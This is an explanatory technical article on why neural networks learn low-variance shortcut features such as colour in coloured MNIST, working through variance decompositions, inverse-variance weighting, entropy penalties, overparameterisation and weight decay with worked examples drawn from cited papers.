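# Why neural networks learn low-variance shortcuts such as colour under maximum-likelihood training and entropy penalties

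## Shortcuts, intended features and the two kinds of variance

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its predictions on a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Coloured handwritten digits are a common example. Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell 3s from 7s, and every 3 in the training pictures is red and every 7 is green. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour both classify these pictures without error, but the person who built the dataset wanted the network to learn the shape rule. If it learns the colour rule instead, nobody will notice until someone tests the network on a green 3 and it labels the digit a 7.

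Researchers make such pictures by colouring MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits. *Deephys* (2023), a paper on finding faults in networks when the data change, gives each of the ten digits its own colour, as in the example.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A rule based on a *shortcut* works on those new examples too, and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the shortcut no longer reliably predicts the label. A rule based on the *intended feature*, the property the designer wants the model to use, such as digit shape, still works on such data.

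*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* gives a toy example in which a network must tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in the other corners. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used that shortcut, though it might have found another.

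Which rule counts as intended depends on the observer, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, and a network cannot infer it from the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) illustrates this with a flipped version of the coloured-digit task, in which colour, rather than the digit, is the reliable feature. The two versions are the same problem in the abstract, so any difference in the results comes from how the network processes colour and shape.

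The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by members of the same group, goes further and concludes that when location and shape are both valid in training, there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either. This does not follow, because the network, loss and optimiser may produce the same preference every time even if the data don't favour either feature. The article itself later says that deep networks always learn the easiest solution available.

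Terms vary between papers. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) calls the digit the "signal" and the colour the "bias". It divides pictures into bias-aligned ones, where the colour rule gives the right label, and bias-conflicting ones, such as a green 3, where it gives the wrong label. The paper's training sets contain a minority of bias-conflicting pictures, so only the digit rule labels every training picture correctly, whereas both rules do when all 3s are red and all 7s are green.

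*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses the terms "core" and "shortcut" features and identifies three existing definitions of a shortcut: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. For coloured digits, the first two definitions coincide, because whoever coloured the digits chose how colour relates to the label. From here on, "shortcut" has the first meaning, because a test set can measure failure under a shift directly.

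The measurement is *out-of-distribution accuracy*, which is accuracy on test data where the link between shortcut and label is absent or reversed. How far it falls depends on how the colours are changed. If the test colours are random, a network that uses only colour is right half of the time on two digits and a tenth of the time on ten. If the colours of two digits are swapped, it is always wrong. *Deephys* has three test versions: the original colours assigned to different digits, a set of new colours, and the original colours with a constant shift. Reassigning the colours should lower a colour-based network's accuracy most, because each colour then matches a specific wrong digit, whereas a slightly shifted red may still be closer to red than to any other original colour.

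Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 dataset also reverses the link between colour and label. It has two classes, two colours and several *environments*, subsets of the data that each come from one set of conditions and have their own correlation between colour and label. It is called "environment-coloured MNIST" here because most papers call every dataset of this family "Colored MNIST". According to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The digit predicts it with 75% accuracy. A rule that uses only colour therefore drops from about 85% accuracy in training to 10% in the test environment, while a rule that uses only the digit stays at 75%. Colour is the better predictor in training, so the network has a reason to use it that it lacks in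 the case of the red 3s.

### What the training loss contains

Maximum-likelihood training means choosing the parameters that make the training labels most probable. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ pictures, $y_i$ for its label, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to label $y$. In classification, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label:

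$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the model gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.99, the picture adds 0.01 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6.

If the label is a number, say +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7, one can model it as the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of fixed size. The same principle then leads to the squared error:

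$$L_{\mathrm{SE}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\right)^2$$

Theoretical work often takes the squared error, because for a linear model its minimum has an explicit formula.

In both expressions the picture enters only through the network's output. Suppose one network classifies by colour and another by shape, and each gives the right label probability 0.99 on every training picture. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.01, and the formula can't separate them because no term refers to colour, shape or what the designer wanted. If the colours were swapped, the first network's cross-entropy would jump to 4.6 while the second's stayed at 0.01, but training never computes the loss on the swapped pictures. The loss distinguishes features only by how well they predict the training labels, and in environment-coloured MNIST colour predicts them better than shape does.

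More data from the same distribution would not reduce a model's reliance on unreliable features. *Entropy Penalty* (Arpit, Xiong and Socher, 2019) makes this point for a linear model, where the best parameters depend on averages over the data distribution, which a larger sample does not change.

### Within-class and between-class variance

A feature, for this purpose, is any number that one can compute from a picture. Call it $z$. Its variance over the whole training set splits exactly into two parts:

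$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid y)\right]}_{\text{within-class}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[z \mid y]\right)}_{\text{between-class}}$$

*Within-class variance* is how much the feature varies among examples of the same class, averaged over the classes. *Between-class variance* is how far apart the class averages lie. In predicting the label from the feature, between-class variance is the signal and within-class variance is the noise.

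The table below applies the split to invented but plausible values, assuming equal numbers of 3s and 7s. "Colour" is the ink's redness minus its greenness, "shape" is a score for how curved the strokes are, and "slant" is how far the handwriting leans, which is the same on average for both digits.

| Feature | Average, 3s | Average, 7s | Standard deviation within a class | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Total variance | Between ÷ within |
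|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 64 |
| Shape | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 6.25 |
| Slant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Colour, ten times fainter | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 64 |

Colour at full strength has a quarter of shape's within-class variance but more than twice its total variance. It is therefore low-variance within a single class, such as the 3s, where it hardly varies, but high-variance across all the pictures, where it varies more than any other feature. Li and colleagues use variance in the second sense. In their account, networks learn features with higher explained variance early in training, and a shortcut has a head start when it determines the leading principal component, the direction in which the pictures as a whole vary most.

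Colour tends to dominate that direction because it changes every inked pixel. Suppose each digit covers 100 pixels on a black ground, with pure red as (1, 0, 0) and pure green as (0, 1, 0). Repainting a red 3 in green changes two channels by 1 in each of 100 pixels, which gives a squared distance of 200. If a red 3 and a red 7 share 40 inked pixels, each has 60 that the other lacks, and the squared distance is 120. Two red 3s by different writers might share 50 pixels, for a squared distance of 100, nearly as large as that between the 3 and the 7. Two copies of the same 3 whose red values differ by 0.1 have a squared distance of only 1. In raw pixels, colour therefore separates the classes widely and varies little within each class, while much of the variation in shape comes from handwriting.

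The bottom two rows of the table show that neither phrase is enough alone. Slant has nearly as much total variance as shape but carries no information about the label. Fainter colour still has a ratio of 64, because rescaling a feature multiplies both parts of its variance by the same factor. But its total variance is far below that of shape, so it is low-variance in both senses and would no longer dominate the principal components. From here on, "low-variance" without a qualifier means low within-class variance.

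Some makers of coloured-digit datasets control the between-class and within-class variance of colour separately. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), each digit has a mean colour, and the colour of each training picture is drawn from a normal distribution around that mean. The variance of this distribution ranges from 0.02 for the most biased training set to 0.05 for the least, while test pictures get their mean colour at random. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) also controls the between-class variance, by placing the ten mean colours as far apart as the colour range allows. When the standard deviation is zero, colour matches the digit perfectly and without noise.

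*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) repeats the design with seven colour variances between 0.02 and 0.05 and finds the test hardest at the smallest variance, since a model can then classify by colour and ignore shape. These comparisons keep the mean colours fixed, so the change comes from within-class variance. However, they do not show that low variance matters in itself, because reducing the variance also makes the colour distributions of the ten classes overlap less, so colour predicts the label more accurately.

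### The remark about a single colour

In an appendix, Arpit and colleagues explain why their own coloured digits have several colours per class. Each digit in their training set ("two-colour MNIST" for short) has two foreground and two background colours that no other digit has. They write that a single colour would be a low-variance feature, and that models prioritise learning such a feature both under plain maximum likelihood and under the penalty the paper proposes against shortcuts. The revised version, *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019), keeps this sentence but calls the penalty a "baseline method".

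Giving each class a second colour raises the within-class variance of colour. If half of the 3s in the table score +0.8 and half +0.3, and half of the 7s score −0.8 and half −0.3, the average for 3s is now +0.55 and the within-class variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.07, above that of shape. Colour still predicts the class, because almost every 3 scores above zero and almost every 7 scores below.

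The evidence that the paper cites supports the remark's claim about the entropy penalty, but not its claim about plain maximum-likelihood training. It comes from artificial data in which all features have the same class averages but differ in their within-class variance. Models trained with the penalty became less sensitive to the noisy features. Arpit and colleagues report that models trained with plain maximum likelihood were highly sensitive to all the features, whatever their variance, so the claim about plain training needs a separate argument. The claim about the penalty is well founded, but it poses a problem for the penalty's inventors. They had described high-variance features as the unreliable ones, but a single colour is unreliable and has hardly any variance.

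### Three entropy terms with different signs

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. People add three terms involving entropy to training losses, and each has a different effect.

| Term | What it adds to the loss | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Representation-entropy penalty | plus the entropy of the network's internal features | makes the features less variable |
| Prediction-entropy penalty, or entropy minimisation | plus the entropy of the output probabilities | makes predictions more confident |
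| Confidence penalty | minus the entropy of the output probabilities | makes predictions less confident |

The penalty of Arpit and colleagues acts on representations and links entropy to variance. If a feature follows a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ within a class, its entropy there is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which falls as the variance falls. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by 0.69 nats. Under the Gaussian assumption, penalising the within-class variance therefore reduces the entropy, and the variance is much easier to compute than the entropy.

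The other two terms depend only on the output. For two classes, the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. Lee's paper on pseudo-labels gives an example of the prediction-entropy penalty. The method treats the network's most probable class for an unlabelled picture as the true label. Lee calls this equivalent to "Entropy Regularization", meaning that it makes outputs more confident. Papers on text generation use nearly the same phrase for terms that make outputs less confident, so the sign of the term is worth checking in every paper.

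Unlike the entropy of a prediction, cross-entropy depends on the true label. If a network gives a green 3 a probability of 0.99 of being a 7, the entropy of its prediction is 0.06, the same as if the digit were a 7, but its cross-entropy is 4.6.

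## How maximum likelihood weights features by their noise

Classical statistics supports the claim that plain maximum-likelihood training prioritises low-variance features, at least for linear classifiers. If the average difference between the classes is the same for two features, the classifier that best fits the training data gives more weight to the one that varies less within each class.

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each picture has features $z_1$, $z_2$ and so on. Within a class, feature $z_j$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $m_j y$ and variance $s_j^2$. The logarithm of how much more probable a value of $z_j$ is in class +1 than in class −1 is

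$$\log\frac{p(z_j \mid y=+1)}{p(z_j \mid y=-1)} = \frac{(z_j+m_j)^2-(z_j-m_j)^2}{2s_j^2} = \frac{2m_j}{s_j^2}\,z_j$$

The terms in $z_j^2$ cancel because the variance is the same in both classes. If the features are also independent of each other given the label, their log-ratios add up to the log-odds of the label:

$$\log\frac{p(y=+1 \mid z)}{p(y=-1 \mid z)} = \sum_j \frac{2m_j}{s_j^2}\,z_j$$

The distance between the two class averages is $2m_j$, so each weight is the class separation divided by the within-class variance, which is called *inverse-variance weighting*. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features and minimises cross-entropy. Its weights converge to these values as the training set grows. Least squares gives the same weights multiplied by a common factor, which does not affect the predicted class.

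The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Making colour ten times fainter divides its class separation by 10 and its variance by 100, so its weight rises tenfold and the prediction stays the same. A typical picture's colour adds $2m_j^2/s_j^2$ to the log-odds, which is twice the ratio in the last column of the earlier table.

When all the variances are equal, the best weights are the differences between the class averages. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses this special case. The best weights for the shortcut and the intended feature are $(\mu_s, \mu_c)$ in the group where the shortcut agrees with the label, and $(-\mu_s, \mu_c)$ in the group where it has the opposite sign. Each set of weights gives the same error rate on its own group, but no single linear classifier is best for both.

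### A worked example

In an invented example, colour is $y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, and shape is $y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. Both features have the same class averages, so they differ only in their noise. Leaving out the common factor of 2, the formula gives weights of 1/0.01 = 100 for colour and 1/0.25 = 4 for shape.

A classifier that uses shape alone makes a mistake when noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes the feature more than 1 in the wrong direction. This happens in 2.3% of cases, so its accuracy is 97.7%. The combined score, 100 times colour plus 4 times shape, has an average of $104y$ and a standard deviation of 10.2, so a classifier that uses it is almost 100% accurate.

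If the test colours are random, half of the pictures have the wrong colour. Their average score is $(-100+4)y = -96y$, which is more than nine standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. No realistic shape can correct an error that large, so the accuracy is 50%. If the colours are reversed, the accuracy is close to zero.

The classifier still gives shape a positive weight, and shape alone would classify 97.7% of examples correctly. But colour's weight is 25 times as large. If the two variances were swapped, the weights would be 4 for colour and 100 for shape, and accuracy would stay close to 100% even with every colour reversed.

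### Colour with exceptions

Most real shortcuts have exceptions. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of the training pictures, and the other 10% have the colour of the opposite class, with the same noise variance of 0.01. The average colour in class +1 is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The exceptions add 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 to the within-class variance, raising it to 0.37. The ratio of the least-squares weights is now about 2.2 (0.8/0.37) to 4.

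| Classifier | Weights, colour : shape | Accuracy in training | Colour random | Colour always reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0 : 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Colour always agrees in training | 100 : 4 | near 100% | 50% | near 0% |
| Colour agrees for 90%, least squares | 2.2 : 4 | 98.1% | 91% | 82% |
| Colour agrees for 90%, cross-entropy | 1.1 : 4 | 98.8% | 96% | 93% |

The least-squares classifier is less than half a percentage point more accurate than a classifier that uses only shape on the training distribution, and about seven points less accurate when colour is random. Someone who compares only training-distribution accuracy would still choose the least-squares classifier.

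The cross-entropy row shows where the Gaussian assumption matters. Within a class, colour now has two clusters, near +1 and −1, which a single Gaussian describes badly. A clear red indicates the correct class nine times out of ten, however pure the red, so it should add log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds, while a typical shape adds 8. Logistic regression comes close to this ratio, but least squares gives colour about twice as much relative weight. With cross-entropy, using colour gains about one point over shape alone and loses less than two when colours are random. Both loss functions use the shortcut, but the choice between them makes a large difference in this example.

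Once some training examples have the wrong colour for their class, the purity of the ink hardly affects the weight of colour. Disagreement between colour and class accounts for 0.36 of the within-class variance of 0.37, so removing the remaining noise would raise the least-squares weight only from 2.16 to 2.22. Colour gets the extreme weight of 100 only when the ink is pure and the colour always matches the class in training, as in a dataset with a single colour per class.

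Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, derive the general formula for an intended feature and a shortcut with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$. They use Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that separates the class averages best relative to the spread within the classes. If the shortcut has the wrong sign in a fraction $\delta$ of the data, then

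$$w_{\text{intended}} : w_{\text{shortcut}} = 1 : \frac{(1-2\delta)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+4\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The classifier gives the shortcut a positive weight whenever the exception rate $\delta$ is below one half, even though the intended feature is no noisier and has no exceptions. The shortcut's weight relative to the intended feature's grows with the noise, because a noisier intended feature leaves more errors for the shortcut to correct. With 10% exceptions, this ratio is 0.02 when both features have a noise variance of 0.01 and 0.33 when the variance is 0.25. It approaches 0.8 as the noise grows further.

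Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues study active learning, which means choosing which pictures to label. They group unlabelled pictures by source, such as the camera or region, and label pictures from the sources where the model is least certain on average. The average score is the sum of the two weights for pictures that follow the shortcut and the difference for exceptions, so exceptions lie closer to the decision boundary. Choosing uncertain sources therefore increases the share of exceptions in the training set, $\delta$, which reduces the shortcut's weight.

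The same reasoning applies to environment-coloured MNIST, where both features are yes-or-no properties. The log-odds are log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour and log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the digit. Colour therefore outweighs the digit whenever the two disagree, and the most accurate classifier on the training distribution makes the same predictions as one that uses only colour.

### Models that can memorise the exceptions

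All this assumes that the model cannot fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, study *overparameterised* models, which are large enough to reach zero training error. They sort the training examples by label and shortcut into four groups, two majority groups where the shortcut agrees with the label and two minority groups where it does not. They measure worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four groups.

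Training uses reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a factor so that all four groups count equally. This sets $\delta$ to one half in the formula above. The shortcut then has the same average in each class and its weight is zero, so a small model should ignore it.

Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples, each with 100 intended features of variance 100 and 100 shortcut features of variance 1. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. Averaging each set of features gives a variance of 0.01 for the shortcut and 1 for the intended features, so this is the worked example with a noisier shape. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. Large models levelled off at about 55%, although their average error was lower. When they replaced the shortcut features with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

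They then varied the shortcut's variance while keeping the intended features' variance at 100. The lower the shortcut's variance was relative to the intended features', the more a large model hurt performance. Small models did better than large ones only when the shortcut's variance was no higher than the intended features'. The size of the majority group also mattered, and large models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size.

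The same pattern appeared in photographs. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was gender. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and overparameterised networks exceeded 60%. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut was the background, water or land. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models with zero training error.

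Reweighting fails in large models because of how cross-entropy behaves on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Once the model's weights separate the data, scaling them up always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and only the direction of the weights converges. Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, and reweighting the examples does not change that direction. It is the direction of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still classify every training example with a margin of at least 1.

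Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with one intended feature, one shortcut and many pure noise features to find out which feature those smallest weights use. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can memorise an example by putting weight on its noise vector, which changes the prediction for that example and almost no other. Each memorised example increases the sum of the squared weights.

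A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that uses the intended feature has to memorise the examples that noise has pushed to the wrong side, a fixed fraction of the training set. If colour is right for 90% of a thousand pictures, a classifier that uses colour has to memorise 100 of them. One that uses shape has to memorise about 23 if shape has a variance of 0.25, and about 159 if the variance is 1. By this rough count, a large model would favour shape in the worked example and colour in the simulation. The count ignores classifiers that mix the two features, but the full proof includes them.

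The theorem covers an extreme case, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every exception and very little noise in the shortcut. Under these conditions, a sufficiently overparameterised model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without the noise features, a reweighted model can keep that error below one quarter with the same proportions. The simulation is better evidence for what happens when the majority makes up 90% of the data.

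Sagawa and colleagues remedy this by discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size. Unlike reweighting, this reduces the number of examples that a shape-based classifier would have to memorise. On CelebA, the method used 3.4% of the training data, and an overparameterised network reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. The method requires the shortcut feature to be labelled in every training example, and it cannot work when every 3 is red, because there are no 3s of other colours to keep.

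Maximum likelihood can favour a shortcut even when it is noisier than the intended feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, assume that the intended feature separates the classes perfectly except for a fraction $\eta$ of labels flipped at random. A classifier based on the intended feature has to memorise only these flipped examples. If the shortcut agrees with the original label in a fraction $\gamma$ of cases, a shortcut-based classifier has to memorise an additional $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ of the training set. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this is 10% of the training set without label noise, but only 5% when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Qiao and Low also assume that the intended feature needs larger weights than the shortcut, so the shortcut-based classifier can have smaller weights overall even though it memorises more examples.

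In Qiao and Low's simulations, label noise raised the error on exceptions much more than on other examples, and more data reduced both errors. The theory was less useful on real benchmarks, where several training methods that resist label noise did not clearly outperform ordinary training. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts do less damage in practice than in such models.

### When retraining the last layer recovers shape

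A network may give shape a small weight in its output and still compute it internally. One could then retrain only the last layer on a few pictures with random colours. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that this works well on standard benchmarks. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that its success depends on the noise levels of shape and colour.

In their model, the label is a function of the intended features plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. In training, the shortcut is a copy of the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, while in testing it is only noise. The combination with the lowest squared error gives the intended feature a share of

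$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

and the shortcut the rest. This is inverse-variance weighting again. With the variances of the worked example, the intended feature gets 0.01/0.26, or 3.8%, and the ratio is 25 to 1 as before.

Ye and colleagues then follow the training of a two-layer linear network, in which the first layer learns features and the second combines them. Suppose for simplicity that the first layer has only one output, a mixture of 3.8% shape and 96.2% colour. Retraining the second layer can rescale this mixture but cannot separate shape from colour, so scaling shape up to its proper size also amplifies the colour noise. If shape has a variance of 1, the best rescaling recovers only about 14% of what shape could explain. If the two noise variances are swapped, it recovers more than 99.9%.

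The same pattern holds in the theorems for wider layers. When the intended feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after retraining converges to at most $1+\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible error. When the intended feature is noisier, the error has a lower bound that can grow with the same ratio.

The experiments started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and created noise by flipping labels. In *Dominoes* pictures, the intended feature is a photograph of an object on top, and the shortcut is a handwritten digit below it. When the photograph was less noisy than the digit, training the network before retraining its last layer gave accuracy up to 6.7 points higher than retraining the last layer alone. When the photograph was noisier than the digit, the extra training reduced accuracy by up to 12 points.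 On Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of the training pictures, the extra training began to reduce accuracy when label noise reached 6%.

The proposed remedy, freeze-then-train, fixes some features before training on the labels. It applies principal component analysis to the pretrained network's features and freezes the leading directions. It then trains the remaining features, 75% by default, on the labels as usual, and again retrains the last layer on data without the shortcut. The frozen directions depend only on the pictures, so they retain shape even if its link to the label is noisy, provided that shape accounts for enough of the variation among the pictures to be among those directions.

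On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, freeze-then-train reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Without label noise it was slightly worse, at 94.5% compared with 95.0%. On CelebA the average gain was only 0.3 points. Freezing all the features, so that only the last layer learns from labels, gave an average of 92.9% on Waterbirds across the noise levels, almost the same as the default version's 93.1%. Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore seems to come from the pretrained features. All these figures depend on having labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

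### Features that depend on each other

The formula assumes that the noise in colour and shape is independent within each class. If it is correlated, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix and $\Delta$ is the vector of differences between the class averages. In the worked example, a correlation of only 0.2 reduces the weight of shape from 4 to zero. A stronger correlation makes the weight negative, because shape is then more useful for cancelling the noise in colour than for identifying the digit.

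*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) applies the covariance formula to training sets that contain no exceptions. It splits the worst-group error into a part that grows as the weights align with the shortcut and a part that shrinks as they align with the intended feature. After ordinary training, the groups with the highest error are typically the ones missing from the training data.

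Colour helps a classifier that already uses shape only if it carries information about the label that shape lacks. In the worked example it does, because shape is a noisy measurement of the label and colour is a second measurement. If the label instead depends only on shape, apart from random errors, and colour is just correlated with shape, then colour adds nothing and its best weight is zero. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study this case and find that linear regression can still learn the shortcut because of *weight decay*.

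Weight decay, also called ridge or L2 regularisation, adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose shape and colour each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label is shape plus noise. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights are 1 for shape and 0 for colour. At a penalty strength of 0.1, they are 0.81 and 0.14, and at 0.6 they are 0.50 and 0.25. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, and because colour usually moves with shape, shifting some weight to colour worsens the fit only slightly. Beyond 0.6, both weights shrink towards zero.

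Bombari and Mondelli prove a version of this for many features and limited data. They replace the intended part of an input with one from an unrelated example and measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without a penalty, this covariance is zero on average. As the penalty grows, the covariance rises and eventually falls. If there is enough data and the intended features are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variances, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies where the covariance is positive and still rising. Tuning weight decay on data from the training distribution will therefore select a model that uses the shortcut.

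The relevant variance here is what colour has left once shape is known, which is $1-\alpha^2$ for a correlation of $\alpha$, or 0.36 in the example. As this variance shrinks, colour predicts shape more accurately, and Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound on the shortcut's influence rises. The bound also rises with the shortcut's variance along its strongest direction. Bombari and Mondelli made the background in pictures of boats and trucks harder to learn by whitening it, which evens out its variance across directions. The model then relied on the background less.

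They also trained a two-layer network, which relied on the shortcut even with almost no weight decay. To explain this, they analyse a model whose first layer has fixed random weights. They show that when this model is very wide, it behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if no penalty is added in training. The size of the penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step between the layers. The penalty was about 0.05 with the common tanh function, and the model used the shortcut, but with a function much closer to a straight line it was about 0.005 and the shortcut had almost no effect.

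Any preference for small weights also makes the scale of a feature matter. Faint colour needs a large weight, which the original formula does not penalise but weight decay penalises heavily. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows the effect in a maximum-margin classifier with many noise features, where about 10% of examples are exceptions to the shortcut. When the shortcut's scale is large enough, the classifier relies on it and uses the noise features to fit the exceptions. After whitening, the classifier's weights depend mostly on the intended feature.

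### Penalties on the weights as a remedy

In other experiments, weight decay reduced the use of shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the worst-group error of overparameterised models but raised their average error. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines methods that use masks to mark the parts of a picture a network should ignore. In one set of experiments, the accuracy of four such methods barely changed with the share of pictures that had masks, but robustness to the shortcut closely tracked the strength of weight decay. The quality of the masks mattered more on a more complex, real-world dataset.

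These results are compatible with Bombari and Mondelli's because the training differs. Sagawa and colleagues reweight the groups, and a strong penalty keeps the model from memorising the exceptions, so reweighting probably works again, as it does in a small model. Bombari and Mondelli don't reweight in their regression, and there the penalty only moves weight from shape to colour.

In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) compare L2 with L1, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero, and EYE, which combines L1 and L2. They divide the inputs into known causes of the label, unknown causes and shortcuts. The penalties apply mainly to the last two, which the model cannot distinguish.

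Every penalty removed the shortcut when it was correlated only with known causes, but L1, L2 and EYE failed when it was correlated with unknown causes. L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, because one shortcut could replace two unknown causes. L2 spread the weight over the shortcut and the intended features, and stronger penalties suppressed both. Only a penalty based on each feature's estimated causal effect still worked. It succeeded because Hong and colleagues had identified the shortcut in advance in the synthetic tests, setting the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature.

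They also claim to prove that L2 never increases the weight of a shortcut, but in the two-feature example above, the penalty raises colour's weight from 0 to 0.14. The proof shows that the weights shrink along the principal directions of the data, but the weight of a single feature can still grow. In some of their own experiments, L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

In the coloured-digit task, colour matched the label in every training picture and was reversed in the test. Penalties between about 0.0001 and 0.1 reduced the weight of colour without spoiling the predictions. But Hong and colleagues had taken the known causes from a second network, trained on digits with random colours, and exempted them from the L1 and L2 penalties. In a language task where the shortcut was the presence of negation words, penalties strong enough to remove the shortcut also made the predictions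 worse.

When a small neural network replaced the linear model, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. A linear model receives colour and shape as numbers and only has to weight them, but a network must first compute them from pixels. Which one it learns first affects what remains to be learned. This may also be why Arpit and colleagues' networks were sensitive to noisy features that inverse-variance weighting would nearly ignore. Once a network classifies almost every training picture correctly, it has little error left to reduce, so its weights can stay far from the optimum for a long time.

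## Which feature gradient descent learns first

Inverse-variance weighting gives the weights a linear model reaches after enough training, but not the order in which it fits the features. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In the early steps, the distance between the class averages matters much more than the noise within a class.

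### The first steps of a linear model

Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and training minimises half the squared error. Every feature averages zero over the training set. Write $C$ for the covariance matrix of the features over the whole training set, $b$ for the vector of their covariances with the label, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. One step changes the weights $w$ by

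$$\Delta w = \eta\,(b - Cw)$$

The weights converge to $C^{-1}b$. Along a principal direction of the data with variance $\lambda$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to that point by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $t$ steps, about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of the initial distance remains, so a direction with ten times the variance needs about a tenth of the steps to cover the same fraction of its distance.

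In the first table, colour has class averages of ±0.8 and a within-class standard deviation of 0.1. For shape, these values are ±0.5 and 0.2. Both features follow the label, so they are correlated, and each principal direction combines them. The first direction is a weighted sum with somewhat more colour than shape, and its variance is 0.91. The second is a weighted difference with a variance of 0.03. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error halves every 7 steps along the first direction and every 220 steps along the second.

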